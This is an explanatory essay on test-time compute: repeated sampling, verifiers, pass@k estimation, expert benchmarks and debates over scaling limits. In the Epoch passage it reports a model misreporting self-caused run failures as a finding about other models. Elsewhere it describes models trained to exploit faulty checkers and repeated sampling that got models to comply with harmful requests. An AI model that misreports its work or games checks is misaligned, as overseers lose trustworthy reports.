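# Whether parallel sampling and iteration let AI systems reach expert performance

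## Attempts, search, iteration and the expert standard

Parallel sampling and iteration are two ways to use more computation on a problem after an AI model has been trained. Researchers call this test-time compute. In parallel sampling, a system makes many independent attempts at once and keeps the best. In iteration, it makes attempts one after another, each using what the earlier ones showed. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) notes that AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, kept improving up to a million attempts per problem. People disagree about how far this can go, and in particular about whether a model that seldom gets a hard problem right can match the best human experts if it has enough attempts.

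### Why the same question gets different answers

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software running it picks one at random according to those probabilities. Raising a setting called the temperature makes unlikely tokens come up more often, while at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely token. Each token affects the probabilities of all later ones, so two answers to the same question can diverge in the first line and end up as quite different programs.

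In practice, even temperature 0 does not give identical answers. In the essay *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines describes giving one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and getting 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The cause was rounding. Computers add numbers with limited precision, so the order of the additions can change the result, and on an ordinary server that order depends on how many other requests arrive at the same moment. With software that fixes the order, all 1,000 texts were identical.

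Accidental variation of this sort is mostly a nuisance, but parallel sampling depends on deliberate variation, which comes from the temperature setting. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested different temperatures on Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. For one of the smaller versions, the best temperature was 0.2 when the model had a single attempt and 0.8 when it had 100. Higher temperatures make the attempts more varied, so a large batch is more likely to contain at least one correct program.

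### One small task, several procedures

To test Codex, Chen and colleagues wrote 164 short programming problems, each with unit tests that pair sample inputs with the outputs a correct program must return. One problem is to write a function that adds up the odd numbers in even positions of a list of whole numbers, counting positions from 0. For the list 5, 8, 7, 1, the answer is 12, because positions 0 and 2 hold 5 and 7. For five 3s in a row it is 9, and for 30, 13, 24, 321 it is 0. The largest Codex model wrote this function correctly in 17% of attempts. The problem is trivial for a current model, but small enough to show how each procedure works.

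An attempt, or sample, is one complete try at the problem. Under parallel sampling, the system might give the model the same instructions twenty times and collect twenty programs. To choose among them, the system needs a checker, or verifier, which accepts, rejects or scores each attempt. Here the checker is a test suite, but for other problems it may be a proof checker, another model or a person. Best-of-n means making n attempts and submitting the one the checker scores highest.

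Checkers make mistakes. Suppose one of the twenty programs adds up every number in an even position without checking whether the number is odd. It returns 12 and 9 on the first two lists, which are both correct, but on the third it returns 54 instead of 0. A test suite with only the first two lists would pass this program. A checker's false acceptance rate is the share of wrong attempts that it passes.

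With iteration, the system would return the faulty program to the model with the test result (expected 0, got 54) and ask for a new version. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) calls this sequential scaling. But *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (2025) uses the same term for breaking a problem into steps or sub-questions, which doesn't require a failed attempt.

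Tree search evaluates attempts before they are finished. The model proposes several ways to begin a program, such as a loop over every second position and a loop over the whole list. A checker scores these fragments, and the system extends the promising ones, branching again at each step. *Scaling Test-time Compute for LLM Agents* (2025) describes beam search, a common form that keeps a fixed number of partial attempts at every step. Tree search needs a checker that can judge an incomplete program, which unit tests cannot do.

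Working systems combine parallel sampling with iteration. For problems from the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, the pipeline in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) generates 40 candidate programs in parallel in each of up to 50 rounds, for a maximum of 2,000 attempts at each part of a problem. The instructions for later rounds include the official verdicts on earlier submissions.

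None of this changes the model, whereas reinforcement learning on checked answers trains it so that attempts a checker accepted become more likely and rejected ones less likely. Another extension is a swarm, in which many agents work on one problem at once and can exchange messages or results. An agent here is a model that uses tools over many steps, for instance to edit files and run programs.

A single attempt by an agent can be very large. When Brown and colleagues tested a model on repairing real software, they counted the entire exchange between the model and its tools as one attempt. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a run on MirrorCode, a programming benchmark, that lasted 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. A hundred runs of that size would cost $260,000, compared with next to nothing for a hundred attempts at the list function.

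### Coverage and how to estimate it

If a model solves a harder problem on 2% of its attempts, a single attempt fails with probability 0.98. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 of them all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. For a set of problems, coverage, usually written pass@k, is the share on which at least one of k attempts is correct.

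Coverage counts a problem as solved even if nobody can tell which attempt was right. In the 2% case, a typical batch of 100 attempts gets full credit with two correct answers and 98 wrong ones.

Nobody knows the 2% in advance, so researchers have to estimate coverage from a record of attempts. They could make k attempts and see whether any passes, but that yields only a yes or a no for each problem, and the result swings widely from one trial to the next. Chen and colleagues instead made n attempts per problem, with n larger than k, counted the number c that were correct, and computed

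pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. The denominator counts all the sets of k attempts that can be drawn from the n on record, and the numerator counts the sets in which every attempt is wrong. Their ratio is the share of sets with no correct attempt, so subtracting it from 1 gives the share with at least one. When fewer than k attempts are wrong, every set must include a correct one and the estimate is 1. Averaging the estimates over all the problems gives the coverage of the problem set. Chen and colleagues used 200 attempts per problem and values of k up to 100. The formula is still the standard one, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) presents it unchanged.

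With 200 attempts and k = 100, two correct attempts give an estimate of 75%, three give 88% and four give 94%. A single batch can therefore be misleading, but if the true success rate is 2%, the estimates from many such batches average 87%, which is the correct value. Chen and colleagues showed that computing 1 − (1 − p)^k from the observed success rate p gives a biased estimate. In the same example it averages only about 80%, because a batch with unusually few successes lowers the average by more than a batch with unusually many raises it.

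The Codex results show how much depends on finding the right attempt. A version of Codex with extra training on short functions solved 37.7% of the problems in one attempt. With 100 attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 77.5% of the problems. When the system had to submit one of those programs without running the tests, it chose the one to which the model had given the highest average token probability and solved 44.5%, so it missed most of the gain from the extra attempts.

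Brown and colleagues call the ability to identify correct attempts precision, and treat it as a separate requirement from coverage. They also note that coverage means little without a limit on attempts, because a model that gives every possible text some probability above zero would eventually solve every problem. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (2026) still lists selecting the correct attempt as one of the two main bottlenecks of parallel sampling, along with the delay that many attempts cause.

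### Four expert standards

An expert standard specifies the human performance a system has to match and the time and resources the humans had. Writers on AI use at least four such standards, often without saying which one they mean.

The most modest expert standard is the work of a competent professional. For *GDPval*, Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited people with at least four years in their occupation, and 14 on average, to build tasks from their own work. A task takes an expert about seven hours. Other professionals in the field then compare a model's finished work with a human's, without being told which is which, and judge which is better. Two human graders agree only 71% of the time. The Remote Labor Index, described in Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, measures whether a paying client would accept an AI's work on freelance projects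 in fields such as architecture and video. Both benchmarks count work that is as good as the professional's or better. At release, the best model met this standard on 47.6% of the GDPval tasks, while the best agent met it on 2.5% of the freelance projects. Part of the gap may come from GDPval's design, which supplies all the context in the instructions and leaves out work that depends on talking to other people. But the kinds of work also differ, so "as good as a professional" is hard to interpret without knowing the job.

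A second standard is the performance of top contestants under time limits. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) gives school students nine hours over two days to solve six problems. Gold medals go to about the top 8%, according to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities?*, and in most recent years a gold has required five full solutions. Programming contests also limit or penalize wrong answers, which severely constrains systems that work by trying thousands of solutions. The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) allowed 50 submissions per problem in 2025, according to *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026). In the International Collegiate Programming Contest, a team event for university students, every rejected submission on a problem that the team later solves adds 20 minutes to its time.

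Winning a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) does not mean someone can do mathematical research. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard has recalled that he arrived at Cambridge with an IMO gold medal and was of no use to the research mathematicians there.

A third standard is the quality that a research group expects from its employees. Epoch AI applies it to its own tasks, which include planning experiments and designing graphics. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, graded models with the group's employee rubric, on which 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The leading models averaged 65%, and Epoch would have rejected or sent back their work on every task if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then reported those failures as a finding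 about the models under test. A month later, Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. Under this standard, unlike in a side-by-side comparison, one serious flaw is enough to fail otherwise good work.

The final standard is solving problems that no expert has solved, where there is no human score to match and no answer key. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the company's launch page for that model, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, and says that the model had already helped to solve long-open problems. Only the work on open problems counts under this standard, since the benchmark's questions have known answers. Failed attempts matter less here than under any other standard, because one correct proof settles an open problem even after ten thousand bad ones. An employer,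 by contrast, wants something closer to all-k success (pass^k), the chance that all k attempts at the same task succeed.

### What a comparison has to state

OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level IMO results in 2025. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad—But Mathematicians Aren’t Impressed*, the mathematician Emily Riehl objected that best-of-n resembles several students working separately and then submitting only the best solution. Human contestants would probably score higher too if the rules allowed this. The IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, said the organisation could not validate how much compute the companies had used or whether people had been involved.

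The number of attempts alone can decide the result. OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) reports that one of the company's systems scored 213 points at the 2024 IOI with the official 50 submissions per problem, and 362 with 10,000. The threshold for gold was about 360. The system generated 10,000 candidate programs for each part of a problem, so the submission count leaves out most of its attempts. A later OpenAI model, o3, scored 396 within the official limit.

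The human comparison needs the same care. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, requires developers to state how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and, if developers call them experts, what their expertise is in.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) describes the conditions for both humans and models in unusual detail. The benchmark tests how well a researcher chooses and interprets machine-learning experiments. Humans and models each had 40 hours on one H100, a high-end AI chip, within a wall-clock limit of 120 hours, and the same AI assistant wrote the code for both. The human score on each task was the best result from at least two experts, who had first been paid to spend 4 to 16 hours reading about the field. Each model's score was an average over six runs, so only the humans benefited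 from best-of-n selection. The strongest model, Opus 5.5, still needed less than half the computing time to reach an equal score (a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37).

It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run, so the same money would have bought about thirty runs for each human one. Those runs would not be equivalent to one run thirty times as long. Jaffe and Sherburn measured time on a single chip, running one experiment after another. They caution that parallel and serial computing are not interchangeable, because more chips allow more experiments in each round, while more time allows more rounds of learning from the results.

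## Three answers to the question

Everyone in this debate agrees that extra attempts help, but they disagree about where the gains stop. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI systems that practice on checkable problems to overtake the best human experts, first in a few fields and by 2030 in all fields. The futurist Ramez Naam thinks that extra attempts mostly make the system faster, and that the underlying model determines how hard a problem it can solve. The AI researcher Jason Wei thinks the answer depends on how easily and accurately someone can check the results. Three computer scientists at Princeton start from a similar premise but reach a more pessimistic conclusion.

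### Practice takes AI past the experts

Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, when he published *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months. He thinks AI will match the best experts in every other field soon afterwards.

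He begins with mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2024, they could barely solve any problem from a high-school competition, and in 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In September 2026, a swarm of 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, in 88 hours.

Patel attributes the speed of this progress to practice. In a passage that Smith (2026) quotes in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, he writes that wherever people can check answers and give AI thousands of rounds of practice, it has gone from worse than most humans to better than the best within a few years. His examples are programming contests and well-defined open problems in mathematics. In Patel's account, an attempt may solve the problem, and if the checker accepts it, the developers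 can also use it to train the next model.

Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher who helped develop the company's reasoning models, argues for spending more computation on a problem without further training. In the interview *Noam Brown* (Patel, 2026), he said that models do better on basically any reasoning benchmark the longer they think. He compared this to giving a student five hours for the SAT, the American college admissions test, instead of five minutes. A model spends the extra time working through cases, ruling out possibilities and building on what it has already found, so it iterates within one very long attempt.

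Nobody wants to wait three years for an answer, so past a certain point the practical way to add more thinking is to run many agents in parallel, just as a founder hires a team. Brown concedes that this is less efficient, because no single agent has all the context, and says that OpenAI does not yet have good science on swarms of this size.

The step from mathematics to AI research is the most original part of Patel's case. The philosopher Toby Ord has written that there is very little evidence that current AI can ask powerful questions or find profound new fields of mathematics. Patel concedes that progress has favored the parts of mathematics where checking is easy, such as finding counterexamples, but he points out that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without the abilities Ord finds missing.

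Patel also thinks those abilities matter less in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand concepts, so the invention of topology was worth more to them than the answer to any single conjecture. AI companies want to know whether a new recipe makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they don't much mind if nobody can explain why it works. He says deep learning has advanced for about 15 years without much new theory. Research of this kind would suit a system that tries one idea after another with enormous persistence and connects results from neighboring fields.

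Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, published in 2017. Many people had already identified attention, its central mechanism, as a good way to train models in parallel and to pass information along a long text. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and friend of Patel's, has a half-written essay on how someone could have invented the transformer two years earlier. If he is right, a system that tirelessly combined existing ideas might have found it sooner, though it is easier to see which ideas belong together after someone has combined them.

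Patel also cites evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research. METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's progress on well-defined tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier. It judged that Anthropic's own use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Smith cautions that METR relied on unpublished data and on Anthropic's internal measure of capability, so outsiders have to guess how much weight to give the result. Anthropic reported that by August, its model Claude "led" more than 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. Patel's figures from OpenAI are weaker evidence because they measure spending rather than results. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from about $1,000 to over $7,000 of agent use a day during the summer.

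Cindy Wu objected on X that improving a score is the easy part, since someone first has to turn a vague goal into a metric that models cannot game, and then supply the data and practice tasks. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies that AI research already has such metrics. When developers train a model on text, they measure how well it predicts text it has never seen, which is what that stage of training is meant to improve. Patel suggests several more metrics, including how fast a system masters an unfamiliar video game and how quickly a model trained only on data from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

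On the data, Patel describes a study with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, which compared the training texts and model designs of 2019 to 2026. Better texts explained more of the progress than better designs. Most of the improvement in the texts came from filtering them better and generating text artificially, and machine-learning researchers can do both without being experts in anything else. This is a good answer for the early stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, but it is less convincing for the later stages, when developers teach a model to do a particular job and somebody has to decide what doing it well means.

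Patel's argument implies that AI will keep solving well-defined open problems in mathematics in large numbers, even if people still have to invent the new theories. It also implies that AI research will be fully automated within a few years. Other professional work is more complicated, because Patel admits that current AI is worse than humans at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor.

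He expects automated AI researchers, not thousands of attempts at editing videos, to fix this. He thinks they will make as much progress in one year as was made between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and that the resulting models will be capable in the general way that people are. His forecast for lawyers and accountants therefore depends almost entirely on his forecast for AI research. If AI research proves hard to automate, the results in mathematics give little reason to expect AI to do expert office work.

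Ethan Mollick, who teaches and studies management, gives a more direct reason for optimism about office work. He used to think people would have to design how agents divide up a job, much as they would build a company. In *The Dot and the Swarm* (Mollick, 2026), he says he was wrong and that AI can learn to organize work too. That removes one obstacle, but a well-organized group of agents can still produce a bad report.

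### Attempts buy speed, and the model sets the ceiling

Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* (2026) that running many agents in parallel adds a lot of speed but much less intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems. On harder problems, the gains from adding agents shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He doubts that even billions of copies of today's models would make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems.

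Repeated attempts can greatly increase coverage, but they help little when the chance of success on each attempt is extremely small. A model that solves a problem on 2% of its attempts will almost certainly solve it within 300. If its success rate is one in a billion, a million attempts give it about one chance in a thousand. Testing only the easier problem would therefore suggest that repeated attempts can solve nearly anything. A slightly better model might raise the success rate on the harder problem from one in a billion to one in a thousand, an improvement that no realistic number of extra attempts could match.

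Naam's main complaint is that several studies predicting an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, assume that extra agents add far more ability than experiments have shown. The experimental evidence is thin, as he admits, and the same results can support opposite conclusions. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, reports an analysis by Toby Ord in which ten times as many agents achieve about as much as three to five times as many tokens from a single agent. Ord agrees with Naam that the best reason to use a swarm is speed. But he had hoped the loss in efficiency would be larger, because swarms this effective make an intelligence explosion more likely.

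Naam's and Noam Brown's views are also closer than they first appear. Brown describes a swarm as a way to go faster, but he also thinks that models give better answers when they think for longer. If he is right, greater speed also lets a swarm do more. A swarm that fits three years of thinking into a few days can solve problems that nobody would have waited for one agent to solve. To reject this, Naam would have to argue that thinking for longer has its own limits, or that the hardest problems are difficult to divide among agents.

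Naam's earlier essay, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), is about recursive self-improvement, the largest proposed form of iteration, in which each generation of AI builds a better one. He estimates that this loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, even if AI did all the research.

Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the usual way to judge whether such a loop can sustain itself. Suppose the resources going into AI research grew tenfold over some period. If the algorithms became more than ten times as good in that time, improved AI could replace the extra resources and progress would keep accelerating. If they became only five times as good, each round of improvement would lead to a smaller one, and the acceleration would fade. Epoch AI adds that the outcome depends on how much of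 the research can happen in parallel. When one experiment has to finish before anyone can design the next, a million researchers wait as long as ten. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert similarly argues in *Lossy self-improvement* (2026) that self-improvement is real but loses too much along the way to cause a sudden takeoff.

Naam cites figures from OpenAI, which used 124 times as many tokens per researcher as before but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments per researcher. If the same relationship held for further increases, ten times as many tokens would yield roughly 25% more experiments. OpenAI's models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their coding benchmark scores had suggested.

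The token figure is good evidence that AI activity does not translate directly into research, but it is weaker evidence about a ceiling on ability. Experiments need chips as well as ideas, so if chips were scarce, the number of experiments would have risen slowly no matter how clever the agents were. A count of experiments also does not measure whether researchers chose better ones.

Naam says that he could be wrong, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He accepts that AI is already superhuman in some narrow areas. He also says that better ways to divide problems among agents could change his conclusion, although these may depend on the structure of machine-learning problems. Noah Smith, who published both essays on his blog, doubts that the issue matters much, since the underlying models keep improving with or without swarms. This is compatible with Naam's argument,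 which is that copies of a given model can achieve only so much, because that limit can still rise every few months as the models improve.

If Naam is right, swarms in mathematics will mostly speed up work that a strong model could have finished alone, and their ability to produce new concepts remains in doubt. AI research will advance very fast by the standards of almost any other technology, but not at a runaway pace. Naam says little about other professions, though his reasoning extends easily to them. A hundred agents could produce a market analysis in an hour, but it would be about as good as the underlying model can manage, and clients who wanted better would have to wait for the next model.

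### The checker decides

Wei's argument in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* starts from the fact that checking an answer can be much easier or much harder than coming up with one. A sudoku takes a long time to solve but almost no time to check. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but anyone can quickly see whether the site works. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as checking the sum. Anyone can recommend a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for the general population would take years.

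Wei concludes from this that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it, which he calls verifier's law. He expects AI to solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. For a task to be easy to verify, he writes, people have to agree on what a good solution is. Checking one solution should take seconds, and it should be possible to check many at once. The result should closely track the solution's quality. Ideally, the check also ranks solutions by quality instead of only passing or failing them.

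Training changes a neural network in many small steps, and each step needs some signal about which attempts were better. A fast, accurate check allows a huge number of steps, each with a lot of information. A trial of the bison diet would yield one noisy result after several years. Karpathy calls verifiability the most predictive feature of what these systems will do well, because it determines how much an AI can practice.

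Wei's favorite example is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and uses the scores to guide further proposals. One of its problems was to find the smallest hexagon that can hold 11 hexagons with sides of length 1. A computer can check any arrangement quickly, and a smaller outer hexagon is always a better answer. Wei notes that when the goal is to solve one valuable open problem, the system does not have to be good at anything else. It therefore does not matter if the system overfits, meaning that it does well on the problems it has practiced and badly on new ones, which is normally a concern in machine learning.

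The boundary between checkable and uncheckable tasks can also move. An answer key makes a competition problem trivial to check, and a thorough set of tests does much the same for a program. Preparing these materials in advance makes the task easier for AI to learn. For some tasks, such materials help only a little. A list of famous Dutch soccer players makes it easier to check an answer to "Name a Dutch soccer player", but many correct answers will not be on it.

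Wei's evidence for the law is that AI has solved most of the benchmarks that researchers have proposed. However, he also says that a benchmark would struggle to become popular if it did not meet at least his first four conditions. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks and cannot show how AI would have done on them. The law also applies only to solvable tasks, so a defender can always say that an unsolved task was not solvable yet. It makes more sense to treat the law as a useful generalization about training than as a strict law.

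Princeton researchers Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan focus on checkers that are quick but can be wrong. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) examines systems that keep generating answers until one passes a check. Such a system can recover from rejecting a correct answer by generating another, but accepting a wrong answer ends the search and gives the user that answer. False acceptances therefore limit accuracy however much computation the system uses. Stroebl and colleagues exempt proof checkers from this argument because a proof that passes is guaranteed to be correct.

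They extend the warning to training, where the next model is trained on wrong answers that the checker accepted and may learn to exploit the checker's weaknesses instead of doing the task. This challenges Patel's account of practice, in which more rounds lead to more skill, because more rounds with a faulty checker can also make a model better at fooling it. The experiments used models from 2024 and earlier and tests written by people, and the researchers left open what would happen with tests written by AI. They propose building much more accurate checkers and suggest that verification should become a research field with its own benchmarks.

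Wei's Instagram example connects the two arguments. A layperson can see in a minute whether the site loads and the photos appear, but would miss a flaw that lets strangers read private messages. The quick check measures only part of what the owner wants, and thousands of attempts would make the site better at passing it.

These arguments imply that AI will succeed quickly in mathematics wherever software can check a proof or score a construction. They give much less reason to expect success at developing new concepts. In an interview, Patel and Grant Sanderson, who makes the 3Blue1Brown mathematics videos, discuss how verifying a conceptual breakthrough can take a century. A definition's value becomes clear when later mathematicians build on it, which takes too long to provide feedback for a training run.

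AI research would split in a similar way. A system would need little human help to search for ways to reduce prediction error, because each run ends with a score. It would have more trouble choosing a research direction whose benefits appear several years later. Patel accepts most of Wei's premise but thinks the checkable part of AI research is large enough to drive progress in the rest.

AI's performance on professional work would be uneven. Wei expects a "jagged edge", with AI far ahead on tasks that are easy to verify and less advanced elsewhere. The tasks AI masters first need not be the ones people find easiest. It could master a difficult calculation with a known test before a routine memo whose value depends on how a particular client reacts to it. On this view, a company that wants expert work from AI should spend less effort on generating attempts and more on identifying the good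 ones.

### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement comes down to questions that experiments and results can answer:

1. **How does the chance of success grow with the number of attempts?** Naam expects the gains to flatten on hard problems. Noam Brown expects more thinking to keep helping.
2. **How well can a system pick the right answer when its checker makes mistakes?** Stroebl and colleagues think that errors in the checker set a limit that no amount of sampling can overcome.
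3. **Does revising a failed attempt beat starting again?** Brown describes models that build on their earlier discoveries, but a model could also get stuck on an early mistake.
4. **Does training on past attempts create new skill?** Patel's forecast requires models to learn things they could not do before. If training only makes occasional successes more frequent, Naam's ceiling is harder to raise.
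5. **Do agents that share findings beat the same number of agents working alone?** If they do, a swarm may be more than a quick way to buy many separate attempts.
6. **What do the attempts and the checking cost?** A thousand cheap drafts are a poor bargain if an expert has to spend an hour on each.
7. **What have these methods achieved where answers are cheap to check?** Patel, Naam and Wei all expect success here, so what matters is whether it extends to problems that seemed out of the model's reach.
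8. **What have they achieved where someone has to judge the answer?** Patel expects automated AI research to close this gap within a few years. Wei's argument implies that it will persist until people find better ways to check the work.
9. **Does success on the best attempt become reliable skill?** Patel's forecast for professional work requires it. His forecast for open problems in mathematics does not.

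## How the chance of success grows with the number of attempts

Much of the evidence on how coverage grows comes from *Large Language Monkeys* (Bradley Brown et al.), which measured coverage as language models made up to 10,000 independent attempts at each problem.

The experiments used five sets of problems. GSM8K contains grade-school math word problems, and MATH contains harder ones. MiniF2F-MATH asks for proofs in Lean, a language in which software can check every step. CodeContests comes from programming competitions. SWE-bench Lite uses real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub, and each fix has to pass the project's own tests. Two sizes of Meta's Llama 3 attempted the first four sets. A DeepSeek model attempted the bug reports, with a limit of 250 attempts per report to save money.

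On SWE-bench Lite, coverage rose from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250. The best system at the time solved 43% in a single attempt. With enough attempts, the weaker models outperformed a single attempt by GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's strongest models at the time, on all five sets. Some very small models improved even more. Pythia-160M, with about a thousandth as many parameters as a large model of the period, went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH.

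DeepSeek's lead over the best single-attempt systems soon shrank. By the time Bradley Brown revisited these results in *Systems and Methods for Improving Large Language Models with Increased Inference Compute* (2025), the best system solved 55% of SWE-bench Lite in one attempt, almost as much as DeepSeek solved in 250. On SWE-bench Verified, a different selection of bug reports, further training raised a small open model's score from 22% to 64%, according to *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026). OpenAI stopped evaluating its models on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 because the benchmark no longer measured frontier coding ability, according to an announcement cited in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026).

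### Why a benchmark improves more slowly than its problems

If each independent attempt at a single problem succeeds with probability p, the chance that all k attempts fail is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially as k grows. When p is 1%, the chance that every attempt fails is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000.

For coverage of a whole benchmark after k attempts, Brown and colleagues found that a curve of the form exp(−a·k^(−b)), with a and b positive, fitted most of their results but fitted the Lean proofs poorly. On this curve, once coverage is high, the share of unsolved problems falls roughly as a power law, k^(−b). Each tenfold increase in attempts then reduces that share by about the same factor, which is a much slower decline than an exponential one.

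In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reexamined the Pythia models' attempts at 128 MATH problems to explain how both patterns could be true. They confirmed that failure fell exponentially on each problem, even though the average followed a power law. Both patterns hold because problems differ enormously in difficulty. After k attempts, a model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and almost none with p well below it. The unsolved share therefore depends on how many problems have a very small p.

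To derive the power law, let f(p) be the density of success chances across the benchmark, so that f is high where many problems have similar values of p. The average chance that k attempts all fail is

F(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k f(p) dp

For large k, only small values of p matter, because the model has almost certainly solved everything else. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to e^(−pk). Suppose also that f(p) behaves like A·p^(b−1) near zero, for some constant A. Then

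F(k) ≈ A ∫₀^∞ e^(−pk) p^(b−1) dp

*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) finishes the calculation with a change of variable, z = pk. Replacing p with z/k and dp with dz/k moves every k outside the integral:

F(k) ≈ A·k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ e^(−z) z^(b−1) dz = A·Γ(b)·k^(−b)

The remaining integral is the gamma function Γ(b), which does not depend on k, so average failure falls as k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues also proved the converse. Under mild conditions, if average failure follows a power law with exponent b, the density near zero must behave like p^(b−1).

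An exception to the power law supports this explanation. The same researchers examined repeated attempts to make AI models comply with 159 harmful requests. For most models, the average refusal rate followed a power law, but one version of Llama 3 complied with every request within the permitted number of attempts. There was no group of requests to which that model was extremely resistant, and its average refusal rate fell faster than any power law.

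The exponent therefore depends on both the model and the set of problems. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that power laws are so common partly because people design benchmarks to include a wide range of difficulty, and partly because researchers prefer to publish striking patterns. An exponent measured on MATH is little help in predicting results on a company's list of unsolved engineering problems.

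### What a small exponent costs

When b is 0.3, making ten times as many attempts cuts the unsolved share almost exactly in half, because it multiplies that share by 10^(−0.3). If 40% of problems remain unsolved after 100 attempts, 20% remain after 1,000, 10% after 10,000 and 5% after 100,000. In general, halving the unsolved share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, which is twice as many when b is 1 and 1,024 times as many when b is 0.1.

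Fitted exponents vary widely. For the smaller Llama 3 model, Bradley Brown's fitted value of b was 0.43 on MATH, so about five times as many attempts would halve the unsolved share. On CodeContests it was only 0.11. His fitted curve for CodeContests gives coverage of about 24% after 10,000 attempts, and extending it suggests that the model would need about five million attempts per problem to reach 49%. Such a long extrapolation isn't very reliable, but it illustrates how many more attempts a small exponent can require.

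A few hard problems also take up most of the attempts. Suppose a system has a perfect checker, stops working on each problem as soon as it finds a correct answer, and gives up after 10,000 attempts. In the example with b at 0.3, 10% of the problems are still unsolved when the system gives up. The power law implies that about 70% of all the attempts went to these problems (the share is 1 − b, for any b below 1). Raising the limit increases the number of attempts that go to unsolved problems, since every extra attempt is on a problem the system has already failed to solve 10,000 times.

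A stronger model can reach the same coverage with far fewer attempts. Brown and colleagues plotted coverage against the number of attempts on a logarithmic scale and found that models from the same family had curves of similar shape, with the stronger models' curves shifted toward fewer attempts. To get from one level of coverage to a higher one, weak and strong models had to multiply their attempts by about the same factor. If a strong model reaches a given level with 10 attempts and a weak one needs 1,000, the weak one will also need about a hundred times as many attempts to reach other levels.

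Levi (2025), in *A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws*, adds an explicit ceiling to the same idea. Levi assumes that an AI system has memorized the answers to some share of the problems but makes mistakes in retrieving them, for instance because retrieval takes several correct steps. It always fails on the remaining problems. The chances of failure on the memorized problems follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. For large k, the gap between coverage and its ceiling again shrinks as a power law, with an exponent of about 0.35 for three models on MATH. At that rate, halving the gap takes about seven times as many attempts.

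Levi also showed that similar curves could arise if attempts at the same problem resembled one another, so that 1,000 attempts were worth far fewer independent ones. In that case, making attempts more varied might help a lot. But Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, measured the dependence between attempts at the same problem and found it to be near zero. Differences in difficulty are therefore the better explanation for ordinary repeated sampling.

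### Forecasting from a small sample

The shape of the curve comes from the spread of difficulty across problems, so researchers can estimate that spread from a modest number of attempts and predict the success rate with many more. The simplest method, estimating p separately for each problem, fails on the hardest ones because a problem with no successes in the sample gets an estimate of zero, and the forecast treats it as impossible.

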